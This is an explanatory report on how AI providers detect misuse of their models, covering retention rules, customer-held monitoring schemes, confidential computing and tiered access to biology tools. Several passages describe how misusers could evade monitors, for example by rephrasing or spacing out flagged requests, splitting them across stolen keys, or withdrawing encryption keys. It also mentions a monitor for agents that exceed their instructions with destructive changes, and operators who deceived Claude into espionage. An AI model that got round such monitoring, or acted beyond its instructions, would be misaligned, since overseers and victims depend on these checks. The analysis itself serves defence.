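A provider can also increase the share of its flags that are correct by searching a smaller group in which misuse is more common. A tip from outside or a known criminal proxy can help identify such a group. If one account in 100 in the group were malicious, about 91% of the first detector's flags would be right without a second check. Even then, most of what the provider finds may be innocent. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

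### Telling a penetration test from an intrusion

Suppose the flag correctly identifies someone using the model to break into a hospital's network. The reviewer still has to find out whether the hospital agreed to it. A tester hired by the hospital will scan the network, break into a weak server, collect passwords and check whether patient records are accessible. An intruder may do the same things in the same order with the same tools. Their logs might differ at the end, because a tester usually copies only a few records as proof instead of taking them all, but that difference would appear too late to prevent the theft.

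Users' descriptions of themselves are poor evidence. In the espionage campaign of 2025, the operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. A professional record can also mislead. One attacker in the September report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had infiltrated and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker could have given a reviewer a genuine payment record as proof of honest security work.

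Under its terms for trusted access, OpenAI counts dual-use work as cyber abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds the authorisation granted. To apply this rule to an agent, a reviewer needs to know whether the agent did what its user asked and whether the system's owner had authorised the request.

The user's instructions are in the log, so software can compare the agent's actions with them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for Astra examines an agent's reasoning and behaviour for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by opening sensitive information without authorisation or making destructive changes that nobody requested. The monitor can pause or end the work, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

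Help Net Security lists monitoring for "actions outside the user's authorization" among GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards. The phrase could refer to what the user allowed the agent to do or to what the hospital allowed the user to do. OpenAI can check the hospital's permission only if it has evidence beyond the user's statement. Without that evidence, monitoring has the same limit as the honeypot test, because an agent that obeys a thief is still following its instructions.

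OpenAI tested its protections with Dragos, an industrial security company, in a controlled laboratory. The requests progressed from mapping a network to extracting sensitive data and operating devices without authorisation. A series like this is hardest to judge at the start, when stopping it would do the most good, because an honest tester also starts by mapping the network.

The best evidence would be a document that the provider gets directly from the hospital, listing the network addresses, dates and methods the test may include. Software could then check whether the agent attacked an unlisted address or continued after the last day. Without such a document, the reviewer could phone the hospital. The reviewer would need to speak to whoever approved the test, since other staff may not know about it. If nobody had approved one, the call would alert the hospital to a break-in.

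OpenAI has the beginnings of such a system in its programme for security companies that serve clients. OpenAI says the safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. A reviewer can compare the log with the defined scope, but the scope proves permission only if the client has confirmed it. For most other users, the reviewer has only indirect clues. For example, a verified testing firm that moves to a new target every few weeks and writes a report after each one is probably serving clients, while an account that targets hundreds of unrelated organisations in a night and keeps whatever data it finds is probably not.

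None of this helps the provider tell the maintainer of the file-transfer program from the thief, since neither needs a system owner's permission to examine public code. The provider may learn which one was dishonest only if that person later uses the same account to attack somebody's server.

### Studying use in aggregate

Flags tend to find kinds of misuse that someone has already thought to look for. To find other kinds, a provider can study how large numbers of people use its model.

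In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that can help detect misuse spread over many conversations. A model summarised each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model titled each group and arranged the groups under broader headings. Analysts could look through the headings without reading the conversations. Clio revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Their coordinated activity broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did.

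A system like Clio is good at finding similar behavior across many accounts. It is less suited to finding one careful thief, whose four requests would probably fall into four large groups of legitimate requests, under headings such as database administration.

Anthropic later added hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Strengthens AI Safeguards for Claude* describes it as a way to detect possible large-scale misuse. A summary of summaries can cover one account's activity through a long task, which a chart of popular topics cannot, so it is more likely to show that the network scan and the database copy were part of the same task. The system that Anthropic opened to business customers in November 2026 also examines requests together, but it produces individual cases for a security team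 to investigate. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), it looks for deliberate misuse and for agents that go beyond what their users intended.

### How much misuse goes undetected?

The 95% catch rate in the example is an assumption. A provider can count the malicious accounts it has caught, but to know what share it misses, it would also have to count the ones it has missed. It can test its detector on past cases or on attacks its own staff have staged, but both may be easier to detect than the operations that have so far escaped notice.

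Checking accounts at random doesn't help much when misuse is so rare. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would contain one malicious account on average, and the reviewer might not recognise it.

A provider can also estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two ways of finding it. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Suppose a provider's monitoring finds 60 operations in a year and outside tips identify 30, including 20 that monitoring also found. Monitoring found two thirds of the operations identified by tips. If it also found two thirds of all operations, there were 90 in total, and both methods missed 20. This estimate again assumes that the two methods are independent. But a careful group is hard for both the provider and outside investigators to find, so the true number of missed operations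 would probably be higher than 20.

Outsiders can't make even this rough estimate, because they don't have the logs or a full list of the cases. The victim of a break-in can sometimes recover the attacker's commands, but usually can't tell whether a model wrote them, or which one.

Each provider also sees only part of some operations. The dating-app studio used models from several companies for different jobs, and the platform for virologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings in both cases with other AI companies, which could then search their own logs. Outsiders would still need the companies to publish more than selected cases. It would also be useful to publish when each detected operation began, to show how long it had gone unnoticed.

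## Can a provider monitor use without reading its customers' data?

A provider can connect requests made days apart only if it keeps some record of them, and those records can be sensitive. A bank's prompts may describe an unannounced merger, and a hospital's may contain patients' test results. Many such organisations want zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Filters can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider has no earlier requests to compare it with.

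Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers and found that they generally understood why a provider would want to keep records, but many still found it difficult to use a model if the provider did so. A company that lets another supplier store its data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Some also work under rules about who may see legally privileged papers or drug-safety reports. Their own security staff have clearance to read this material, but a reviewer at an AI company usually doesn't.

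### The 30-day rule and what replaced it

Anthropic's safety roadmap says the company finished an internal report on data retention in March 2026. On June 9 the company began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5. The rule made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations, but it affected organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that the rule overrides any earlier promise of zero retention.

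Some of the loudest objections came from customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies use models from many developers. Those developers had previously never seen Bedrock customers' prompts. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted to use Fable 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. A German user called this requirement a deal breaker. US law requires a contract before a supplier may handle patient records, and one user with health data, who had such a contract with Amazon but not with Anthropic, asked how to get one. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, worried that US authorities could demand European companies' data once Anthropic held it.

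The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on questions it keeps private. It declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because it did not want to expose those questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

In August Anthropic called its data-logging rule essential for catching attacks that span many requests, but admitted that it posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and on August 19 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that the system is for eligible business and API customers, and that ordinary ChatGPT users keep their existing data settings.

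Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, 12 weeks after the 30-day rule took effect. It opened a public beta on November 23. Customers must still keep 30 days of records, but they can keep them in their own cloud storage.

By late November, eligible customers could use the Anthropic system directly or through Amazon or Google, with Microsoft still to come. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access. The system also does not cover some uses of Claude, including uploaded files, batch jobs and Anthropic-hosted agent sessions. Abdullahi adds that it excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, so it may not yet help some of the hospitals that need it. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, but the Russian outlet iXBT reported on November 28 that only a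 small group of companies could use it and that OpenAI had given no date for a wider release.

### One pattern under three arrangements

Suppose the four requests from the hospital break-in, from the network script to the database copy, come from a bank's account over ten days.

Under the June rule, Anthropic stores all four requests. Its software compares them and flags them, and an approved reviewer opens the conversations. The reviewer can see that the target is a hospital, ask the bank about it and recommend closing the account. But the reviewer may also see confidential bank business in the same conversations.

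With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the requests and answers go into the bank's cloud storage, and Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copies after the transfer. Anthropic's software scans the stored records. If it connects the four requests, it creates a Safety Case, a file that lists the category of harm, the case's status and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. The bank's security team opens the transcripts, decides what happened and reports back. Anthropic knows there is a case but can't read the conversations to find out which network the account was probing.

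With Private Safety Processing, the records stay on infrastructure the bank controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with a key the bank holds. The bank gets a full alert. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose which conversations to share.

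| | 30-day rule, direct from Anthropic | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content? | Anthropic | Customer, in its own cloud account | Customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys? | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer chooses to manage them | Customer | Customer |
| What does the provider's software see? | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers |
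| What do the provider's staff see? | Flagged conversations | Information about the case, without the conversations | Category and severity of the alert |
| Who reviews a flag? | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's security team | Customer checks the content; OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| Who can cut off access? | Anthropic or the customer | Anthropic or the customer | OpenAI or the customer |

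The middle column describes a customer that has turned on customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review. Anthropic offers each of these options separately.

A category and a severity level are weak evidence for closing an account. "Cyberattack, high severity" could equally describe a break-in or a penetration test that a hospital paid for. If OpenAI acts on the label alone, it will sometimes cut off honest customers. Waiting for an explanation gives anyone who is misusing the system more time to continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details on how the system would handle false positives.

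### Sending the flag to the customer

Review by the customer works best against an outsider with stolen credentials. Suppose a thief copies the API key of a program that a bank uses to summarise loan documents, then uses it to probe a hospital's systems. An Anthropic reviewer might wonder whether the bank had started doing security testing, but the bank's staff would know that a loan program has no reason to write login scripts. They can cancel the key, look for the leak and check what else the thief reached. They also have a strong motive to do so, since the bank is a victim too.

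Anthropic points out that stolen credentials are hard to detect without watching traffic over time, which gives banks a good reason to want monitoring. But an intruder may have stolen other credentials too. Someone who controls the bank's cloud account might be able to delete the Safety Case before anyone opens it, or read up to 30 days of stored conversations. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the records in a separate account with different administrators.

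A dishonest employee is harder to catch because the account and the person using it are both genuine. Here too, the employer knows things that the provider doesn't, such as the employee's job and whether a manager assigned the work. Large companies have long monitored their staff for misconduct, so a Safety Case can go to people who already handle such investigations.

Alerting the customer helps much less if the culprit receives the alerts. At a testing firm with six employees, the same person might administer the Claude account, run the tests and answer the Safety Cases. Even an honest employer may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly. The bank could then close the case truthfully without telling the hospital that someone had copied its patient records. Anthropic could not tell the hospital either, because it would not know which hospital was involved.

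If the organisation itself is the misuser, it receives the flag. It can reply that the alert was false and use the transcript numbers to identify which conversations triggered it. It could then rephrase those requests or space them further apart. Anthropic has found such organisations, including the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites. Most would probably fail an eligibility check for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but a convincing front company might pass, as might an established company whose managers later decided to break the law.

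Anthropic cannot check a customer's explanation of a flag against the transcripts, as it could under the June rule, so it has to rely partly on eligibility checks to decide beforehand which customers to trust. A large bank with regulators and a full-time security team is a reasonable choice. A lone lawyer may have equally confidential files but is less likely to have staff who can investigate an alert.

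### What the provider can still do

The provider still runs the model, so it can filter every request and close an account. It can also look for suspicious patterns in the alerts. If a customer dismisses 12 serious alerts in a month and similar customers dismiss one or two, the provider could ask why. It could make further access depend on the customer showing the flagged conversations to the provider, or to an outside investigator both sides accept. This would expose only a small part of the customer's data.

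Such a policy would heavily burden security companies, whose legitimate work triggers many alerts. A provider could compare them with each other instead of with banks, which would give them a higher threshold, but a misuser posing as a security company would get that threshold too.

Customer-held records make it harder to link activity across organisations. Suppose a thief has stolen keys from four companies and sends one of the four requests through each. If each company keeps its own records and the software scans them separately, each scan finds a single ordinary request and raises no alert. Under the June rule, Anthropic held the records of all four companies and could in principle have compared them. To make that comparison possible again, the software would have to take some trace of each request out of the customer's storage, such as a fingerprint of the target's address, and many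 customers might not accept that.

The provider also learns less from each case. Anthropic's reports on criminals' methods depend on its investigators reading what the criminals wrote. If customers report only whether a case was real, and do so honestly, Anthropic will know how often its detector was right but will learn little about what the attackers did or which attacks the detector missed.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says zero data retention moves the burden of investigation rather than removing it. The extra work may be acceptable for large companies, but smaller ones have to employ someone to read a new queue of alerts. Help Net Security makes the same observation about regulated firms in general.

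Software may eventually take over part of this work. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 1, 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, at first only for possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Such a system could read the four requests, identify the target as a hospital and give a more useful report than a category and a severity level. It would still be hard for the system to establish whether the hospital had agreed to a test. A fuller report would also reveal more about the customer, so the two sides would have to agree on how much it may contain.

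### What customers have to take on trust

Both companies promise that their employees cannot read the records, but their software can still read them. As the DeepLearning.AI comparison explains, software has to decrypt data to scan it, wherever the data is stored. A customer therefore has to trust that the software sends out only what the provider has described, deletes its working copies and does not start scanning for something else after an update.

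Customers also don't know exactly what will trigger an alert. According to the same article, which appeared before the Anthropic beta opened, neither company had disclosed its criteria or published an independent audit of its design. Anthropic had published a technical paper on the June rule, and OpenAI had promised one on Private Safety Processing for September. The companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, since an attacker who knew the exact rules could avoid them. An auditor could inspect the rules under a duty of confidentiality, though customers would then have to trust the auditor.

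Promises about data retention can fail, especially when several companies handle the same request. Abdullahi reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, dropped three providers after researchers found that some prompts had been exposed or sent through undisclosed third parties. It also removed 125 model connections from the list of those that qualified for zero data retention.

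When stored records are encrypted with a key the customer holds, someone who copies the files from OpenAI's servers cannot read them without that key, and OpenAI says its staff have no copy of it. But the monitoring software needs unencrypted text to check a prompt, and the model needs it to write an answer, so this encryption does not hide the prompt from the computer that processes it.

A customer with its own keys can also protect itself by withdrawing them if it loses confidence in the provider, but a dishonest customer could withdraw them to stop the monitoring. The provider would have to notice that its scans were failing and refuse further requests until the scans worked again.

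Access logs let people check afterwards whether someone has read the data. For records it stores, Anthropic describes a tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress, and it offers eligible organisations audit logs of access to their data. Logging should discourage a curious employee, but it doesn't prevent the employee from reading the data, and it covers only access through the logged route. A customer that stores its own records has a further safeguard, because its cloud account can log each time Anthropic's software opens a file. The customer could then see if the software read files far more often than its occasional scans require, but not what the software did with the text.

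Confidential computing goes further by using secure hardware. A processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can also sign a statement of which program it has loaded, which is called remote attestation. A customer's key service checks the signature, compares the program's digital fingerprint with an approved one and releases the key only if they match. If OpenAI secretly replaced the monitoring program with one that copied out whole conversations, the fingerprint would change and the new program would not receive the key.

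Tetali argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a written policy. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, but also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because monitoring software has to change as attackers do, and someone must approve each new version's fingerprint. A matching fingerprint shows that the approved program is running but not that it is harmless, so someone the customer trusts still has to examine the code.

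It would help if customers could inspect everything that leaves the protected area. If an alert to the provider can use only one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, it has 64 possible forms. That is six bits of information, less than one letter of ordinary computer text. Even badly written or dishonest software could not send a merger plan through one such alert. It could in theory spell one out over thousands of them, but the customer would notice so many alerts.

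OpenAI is testing a related product, Private Inference, which uses secure hardware to hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model is processing them. Sam Altman announced the test on November 25. OpenAI invited only a few customers and said it was acquiring more confidential computing capacity, but it did not disclose the technical design or a launch date. Monitoring software could still work if it also ran inside the secure hardware, but OpenAI's investigators could then read only what the customer chose to show them.

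Encryption does not settle what a court may order. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the court made the company keep users' conversations that it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Customer-held storage creates records that would not otherwise exist, and a court could presumably order the customer to produce them. The DeepLearning.AI article says neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could also obtain them.

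### Cloud companies and exceptions

Many banks and hospitals already store data with cloud companies, so some of the objections disappear if the cloud company keeps the records instead of the model's developer. Amazon has moved in this direction since June. Its cloud division, AWS, has retired the setting that drew the complaints. AWS's *Data retention* now says that AWS keeps Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them itself, without sharing them with Anthropic. AWS's guidance differs on how much its staff may read. That page allows review of any Fable request, while AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions human review only for traffic that classifiers have flagged.

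For OpenAI's main models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic. This exposes less customer data, but a slow attack made of requests that each look harmless may leave no record.

Google Cloud logs all prompts and answers for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and for several OpenAI models, and keeps them for up to 30 days. Google employees may read flagged prompts, and customers cannot encrypt these logs with their own keys. Google also tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must share this data with Anthropic. If a customer has a negotiated master agreement, Google keeps the logs for its own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) model inside the customer's environment, and its staff do not read them. Customers who accepted Google's standard online terms don't get this exemption.

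When customers use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards through Bedrock or Google, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security. That may satisfy a bank's lawyers, but it further divides the evidence of misuse between companies. If a thief used one stolen account through Amazon and another directly from Anthropic, each company would have only part of the evidence. If AWS suspects misuse on Bedrock, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask about it, which is little use if the thief controls that address.

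Zero data retention has exceptions even for customers who qualify. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible examples for staff to review. AWS may also store and review such material. Anthropic's 30-day rule lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic also keeps other records longer if the law requires it.

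The largest exception is a temporary one that Anthropic granted in September, giving customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. On Bedrock, the exemption runs through December 31, 2026. While it lasts, the software has no stored conversations from these customers to compare. Anthropic had called such records essential only weeks earlier. Few of these companies are likely to misuse the models themselves, but they are attractive targets for credential thieves. During the exemption, a thief with a stolen key has to get past only the filters on each request and any monitoring the company does itself.

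## Does controlled access work for biology as it does for cybersecurity?

OpenAI and Anthropic control access to their models' biological and hacking abilities in much the same way. But the two fields differ in what defenders can do with early access and in what a wrongdoer needs besides the model's answer.

### Early access, materials and lasting harm

Software defenders can use early access to remove the weakness itself, as Mozilla did when it patched 271 flaws in Firefox. Defenders in biology can't remove the human body's weaknesses in the same way. They can use a model to help design a vaccine, but they then have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and it may work against only one disease. A head start of a few months is probably less useful in biology, though it helps more with defences that work against many diseases, such as early detection of outbreaks. In *Strengthening societal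 resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI argues that AI should give an advantage to the institutions that prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, and it offers vetted partners access to build tools for this purpose.

A wrongdoer in biology faces obstacles that a hacker doesn't. An exploit works as soon as someone runs it, but using biological instructions takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and experiments often fail for reasons that no written method mentions. One leaked biology answer is therefore likely to do less harm than one leaked exploit. Laboratory work also takes weeks or months, so a review that would be far too slow to stop a three-hour attack on a cloud system might still stop a biological project, but only if the user keeps coming back with questions.

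The worst outcomes in biology are also harder to reverse. A company can restore a wrecked server from a backup, although it can't take back stolen data. An outbreak could kill people and spread far beyond where it began. The physical obstacles make an attack less likely to succeed, but a successful one could do far more harm. That is a good reason to be strict about a small set of requests, even if doing so stops some honest work, but a much weaker reason to restrict biology in general.

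### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

Anthropic's first filters on Claude Fable 5 restricted much ordinary biology. After the June launch, AI researchers criticised the switch to an older, weaker model for such questions, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. On August 7 Anthropic changed the filters, having rewritten the rules that separate allowed from restricted content with advice from experts and retrained the classifier on them. In its tests, the new filters made these switches about 85% less often for biology, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

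The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug development, as The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports. The 85% figure covers only how often the filter intervened, not how many dangerous requests the new filter lets through.

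Professional biologists had to wait for a vetting programme. On August 27, in *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic said it was setting one up with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. In early September, the Life Sciences Verification Program was open by invitation only, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, a firm that advises life-science companies on AI. By late November, researchers could apply, and those who passed could use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

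Approval loosens the filters but does not remove them. IntuitionLabs notes that Mythos 5.1 ran classifiers for the same categories of harm as Fable 5, with a different threshold for approved users. The 30-day retention rule for Mythos models also applies to approved biologists by default. Anthropic lets eligible members of its cyber programme keep zero data retention for now if they already have it, but it announced no such exemption for life scientists.

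### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI offers organisations its general models through one programme and its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, through another. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants for the general models need a verifiable identity, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits its mission. Customers may use the models only for the work described in their approved application, such as vaccine development or supervised teaching.

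OpenAI also asks the organisation to attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. If someone sues OpenAI over a use that broke the terms, the organisation must cover the cost, unless it is a government body that the law bars from agreeing to this. That gives a university or drug company a financial reason to watch its own staff, which matters because OpenAI can't easily check the attestations.

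GPT-Rosalind has been available to selected institutions since April 2026. OpenAI's *Request access* says these institutions must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, give access only to people with an approved need, and withdraw it promptly when the need ends. The person who applies must pass a government ID check. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher among the first customers. Both biology programmes are for organisations, whereas Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower cybersecurity tier, also admits individuals.

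Relying on organisations has an advantage in biology. A funder and a biosafety officer have often approved a research project before it begins, so a provider could check the project with them instead of trusting the applicant alone. In cybersecurity, a penetration tester's permission changes with every client.

The weakness is that the organisation itself may be the danger. Anthropic reported five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which it blocked work that could have supported biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that a grant application on the chikungunya virus had links to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. Another application came from a state-associated laboratory with access to high-containment facilities. Laboratories like these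 could probably show that their staff, funding and biosafety office are real. Anthropic can refuse applicants from certain countries or with military ties, but the research in these cases also had legitimate uses, so a refusal may stop work on a vaccine.

### How much do the models help?

In one of the five cases, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using it to plan studies, analyse data, interpret experiments and write. Claude did not do biology at an expert's level, and Anthropic estimated that it gave only limited "uplift", meaning help beyond what the researcher could have managed without it.

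This is weak evidence about the strongest models, because Anthropic's filters had limited the researcher to weaker ones. It is also the company's own judgement of a single user. Nobody can observe how the same researcher would have done without Claude, so a reliable estimate of how much it helped would require comparing similar people working with and without a model.

Models are good at some design work. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model 24 hours to design new proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common step in developing drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, so its underlying skill is about the same. IntuitionLabs, citing Anthropic, reports that proteins designed by Mythos 5.1 attached ten times as strongly in laboratory tests as the best entries in a design competition.

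These were useful proteins, and someone still had to make and test them. An expert with a laboratory may gain a lot from help with design, because design could be what was holding up the work. A novice could not use a good design unless the model could also teach the practical skills. High design scores are therefore stronger evidence of risk from trained people than from amateurs.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for basing its overall conclusion about chemical and biological risk largely on subjective evidence. It asks Anthropic to give the model more computing power during tests, or to show how the scores change with more, since a model that stops thinking early may look less capable than it is. It also says that Anthropic gave outside groups a version similar to the final model to assess other risks, such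 as autonomy, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological risk.

There has been some outside scrutiny. IntuitionLabs reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio received an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk assessment and 110 pages of further material, and that the safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in a SecureBio benchmark. But reading a company's assessment is less rigorous than repeating its tests, and a refusal rate measures only the filters, so it doesn't show how dangerous the model would be in the hands of an approved user or someone who got past them.

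### Tools that academic groups give away

In biology, the problem includes specialised tools as well as general language models. Researchers train these tools on biological data to make predictions or designs. Many of the developers are academic groups with no staff to vet users, and journals and funders often require them to publish their data and tools.

Some developers already set conditions on access to their biology models. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, through an interface it runs. People with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can also download the weights. This arrangement protects Google's commercial interests as well as the public, and it gives academics the least supervised form of access.

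*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a general system that sorts tools into four levels of risk and sets conditions for each. Carter and Butchello wrote the paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
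|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of proteins or genomes, not tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to need the tool |

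Above the lowest level, API access requires the same checks as a download one level down, because the developer can monitor API use and keep its safeguards in place. The simplest check confirms an email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution. To check that a user has a reason for access, the developer might hold a video call or look at identification, and would look for publications or other signs that the user is a scientist. To check a specific project, it would ask for funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

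A tool moves up the scale if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Developers also have to consider the code and training data, because anyone with both and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. Withholding the weights of a small model that is cheap to train achieves little if the code and data are public.

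If a doctoral student builds a level 3 tool and then graduates, someone else in the group has to answer access requests for years, check that each applicant is genuine, and pay for hosting and legal advice. Carter and Butchello report that groups with few resources or high staff turnover might struggle to keep up even a simple registration system. Their interviewees at US national laboratories were confident that they could manage it.

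They therefore recommend shared platforms that would host tools and vet users for many groups, with funders paying for the computing. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to offer tiered access to the data and tools on its pandemic preparedness platform. NTI intends to define the risk levels more precisely and to help build a platform that demonstrates the idea.

Shared platforms would help more with staffing than with rating how dangerous each tool is. Most developers have no biosecurity experts, and a group that rates its own tool as dangerous gives itself more work and may find it harder to publish, so some will probably choose the lower level when in doubt. A funder or journal could correct for this by requiring an outside rating before release.

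Another option is to control access to data before anyone trains a model on it. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used in training. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) pairs the NTI framework with a policy paper in the journal *Science* on governing such data. Restricting the most dangerous data would also prevent developers of open-weight models from training on it, but it would slow honest researchers who need the data for vaccines.

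### Do these rules favour rich institutions?

A large drug company can easily name someone to oversee insider risk, while a laboratory with five members may have nobody to spare. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that common measures of legitimacy favour well-funded, established institutions over new or poorer ones, particularly those in the Global South. Some scientists may also be reluctant to identify themselves because they fear losing funding or being intimidated over their research interests. A platform run by the US government might put off researchers abroad.

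Restrictions can also slow people who would eventually qualify for access. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted places, but biologists and chemists could use only its Opus models.

Open weights are less accessible than they seem. A researcher who downloads a model still needs computers to run it and the skill to get useful results, whereas an API supplies the computing and can be easy to use. A small laboratory might therefore get more from a well-run platform than from a free download. Carter and Butchello also recommend that platforms use transparent criteria and apply them consistently. One person they interviewed wanted a human, rather than automated checks, to judge each applicant's evidence.

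The reply is convincing for tools at the lower levels, where an API needs few checks or none. It is less convincing for GPT-Rosalind, because ease of use doesn't help a laboratory that can't get access. OpenAI could reduce this gap in access by letting a university or funder oversee many small groups, though OpenAI would then know less about each group.

### Checks on DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a biological design real often has to order DNA from a company that makes it. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, they may only confirm that the customer belongs to a suitable institution. If something does match, they often ask for documents about the institution and signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello note that these checks go further than those they propose for even the riskiest AI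 tools, which makes sense because the company ships a physical product.

Screening DNA synthesis orders can catch misuse that an AI provider can't. It works the same way whether the customer used Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. It could also expose someone who got a dangerous design by asking several providers harmless-looking questions, because the order shows what the person wants to make. An AI provider sees only the conversation and usually doesn't learn whether anyone acted on it.

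AI design tools can weaken this check because they may produce a sequence that works like a known toxin without closely resembling it. Microsoft researchers tested screening methods against such sequences in a study published in *Science*. They judged some of their data and tools too risky to publish openly, and arranged tiered access to them with a biosecurity organisation, IBBIS. NTI says it has helped develop a metadata standard that would let DNA companies see what an AI-generated sequence is supposed to do. The standard should make legitimate orders easier to assess, but a dishonest customer could remove or falsify the metadata.

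Each DNA company sees only the orders it receives, and some wrongdoers may not need to order any DNA. The state-associated laboratory in Anthropic's report, for example, described work with live viruses. DNA screening is probably a stronger obstacle for a novice who has a model but no materials than for a laboratory like that one. The main outside checks on such a laboratory are the AI provider's filters and whoever oversees the laboratory.

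## How long does restricting access help?

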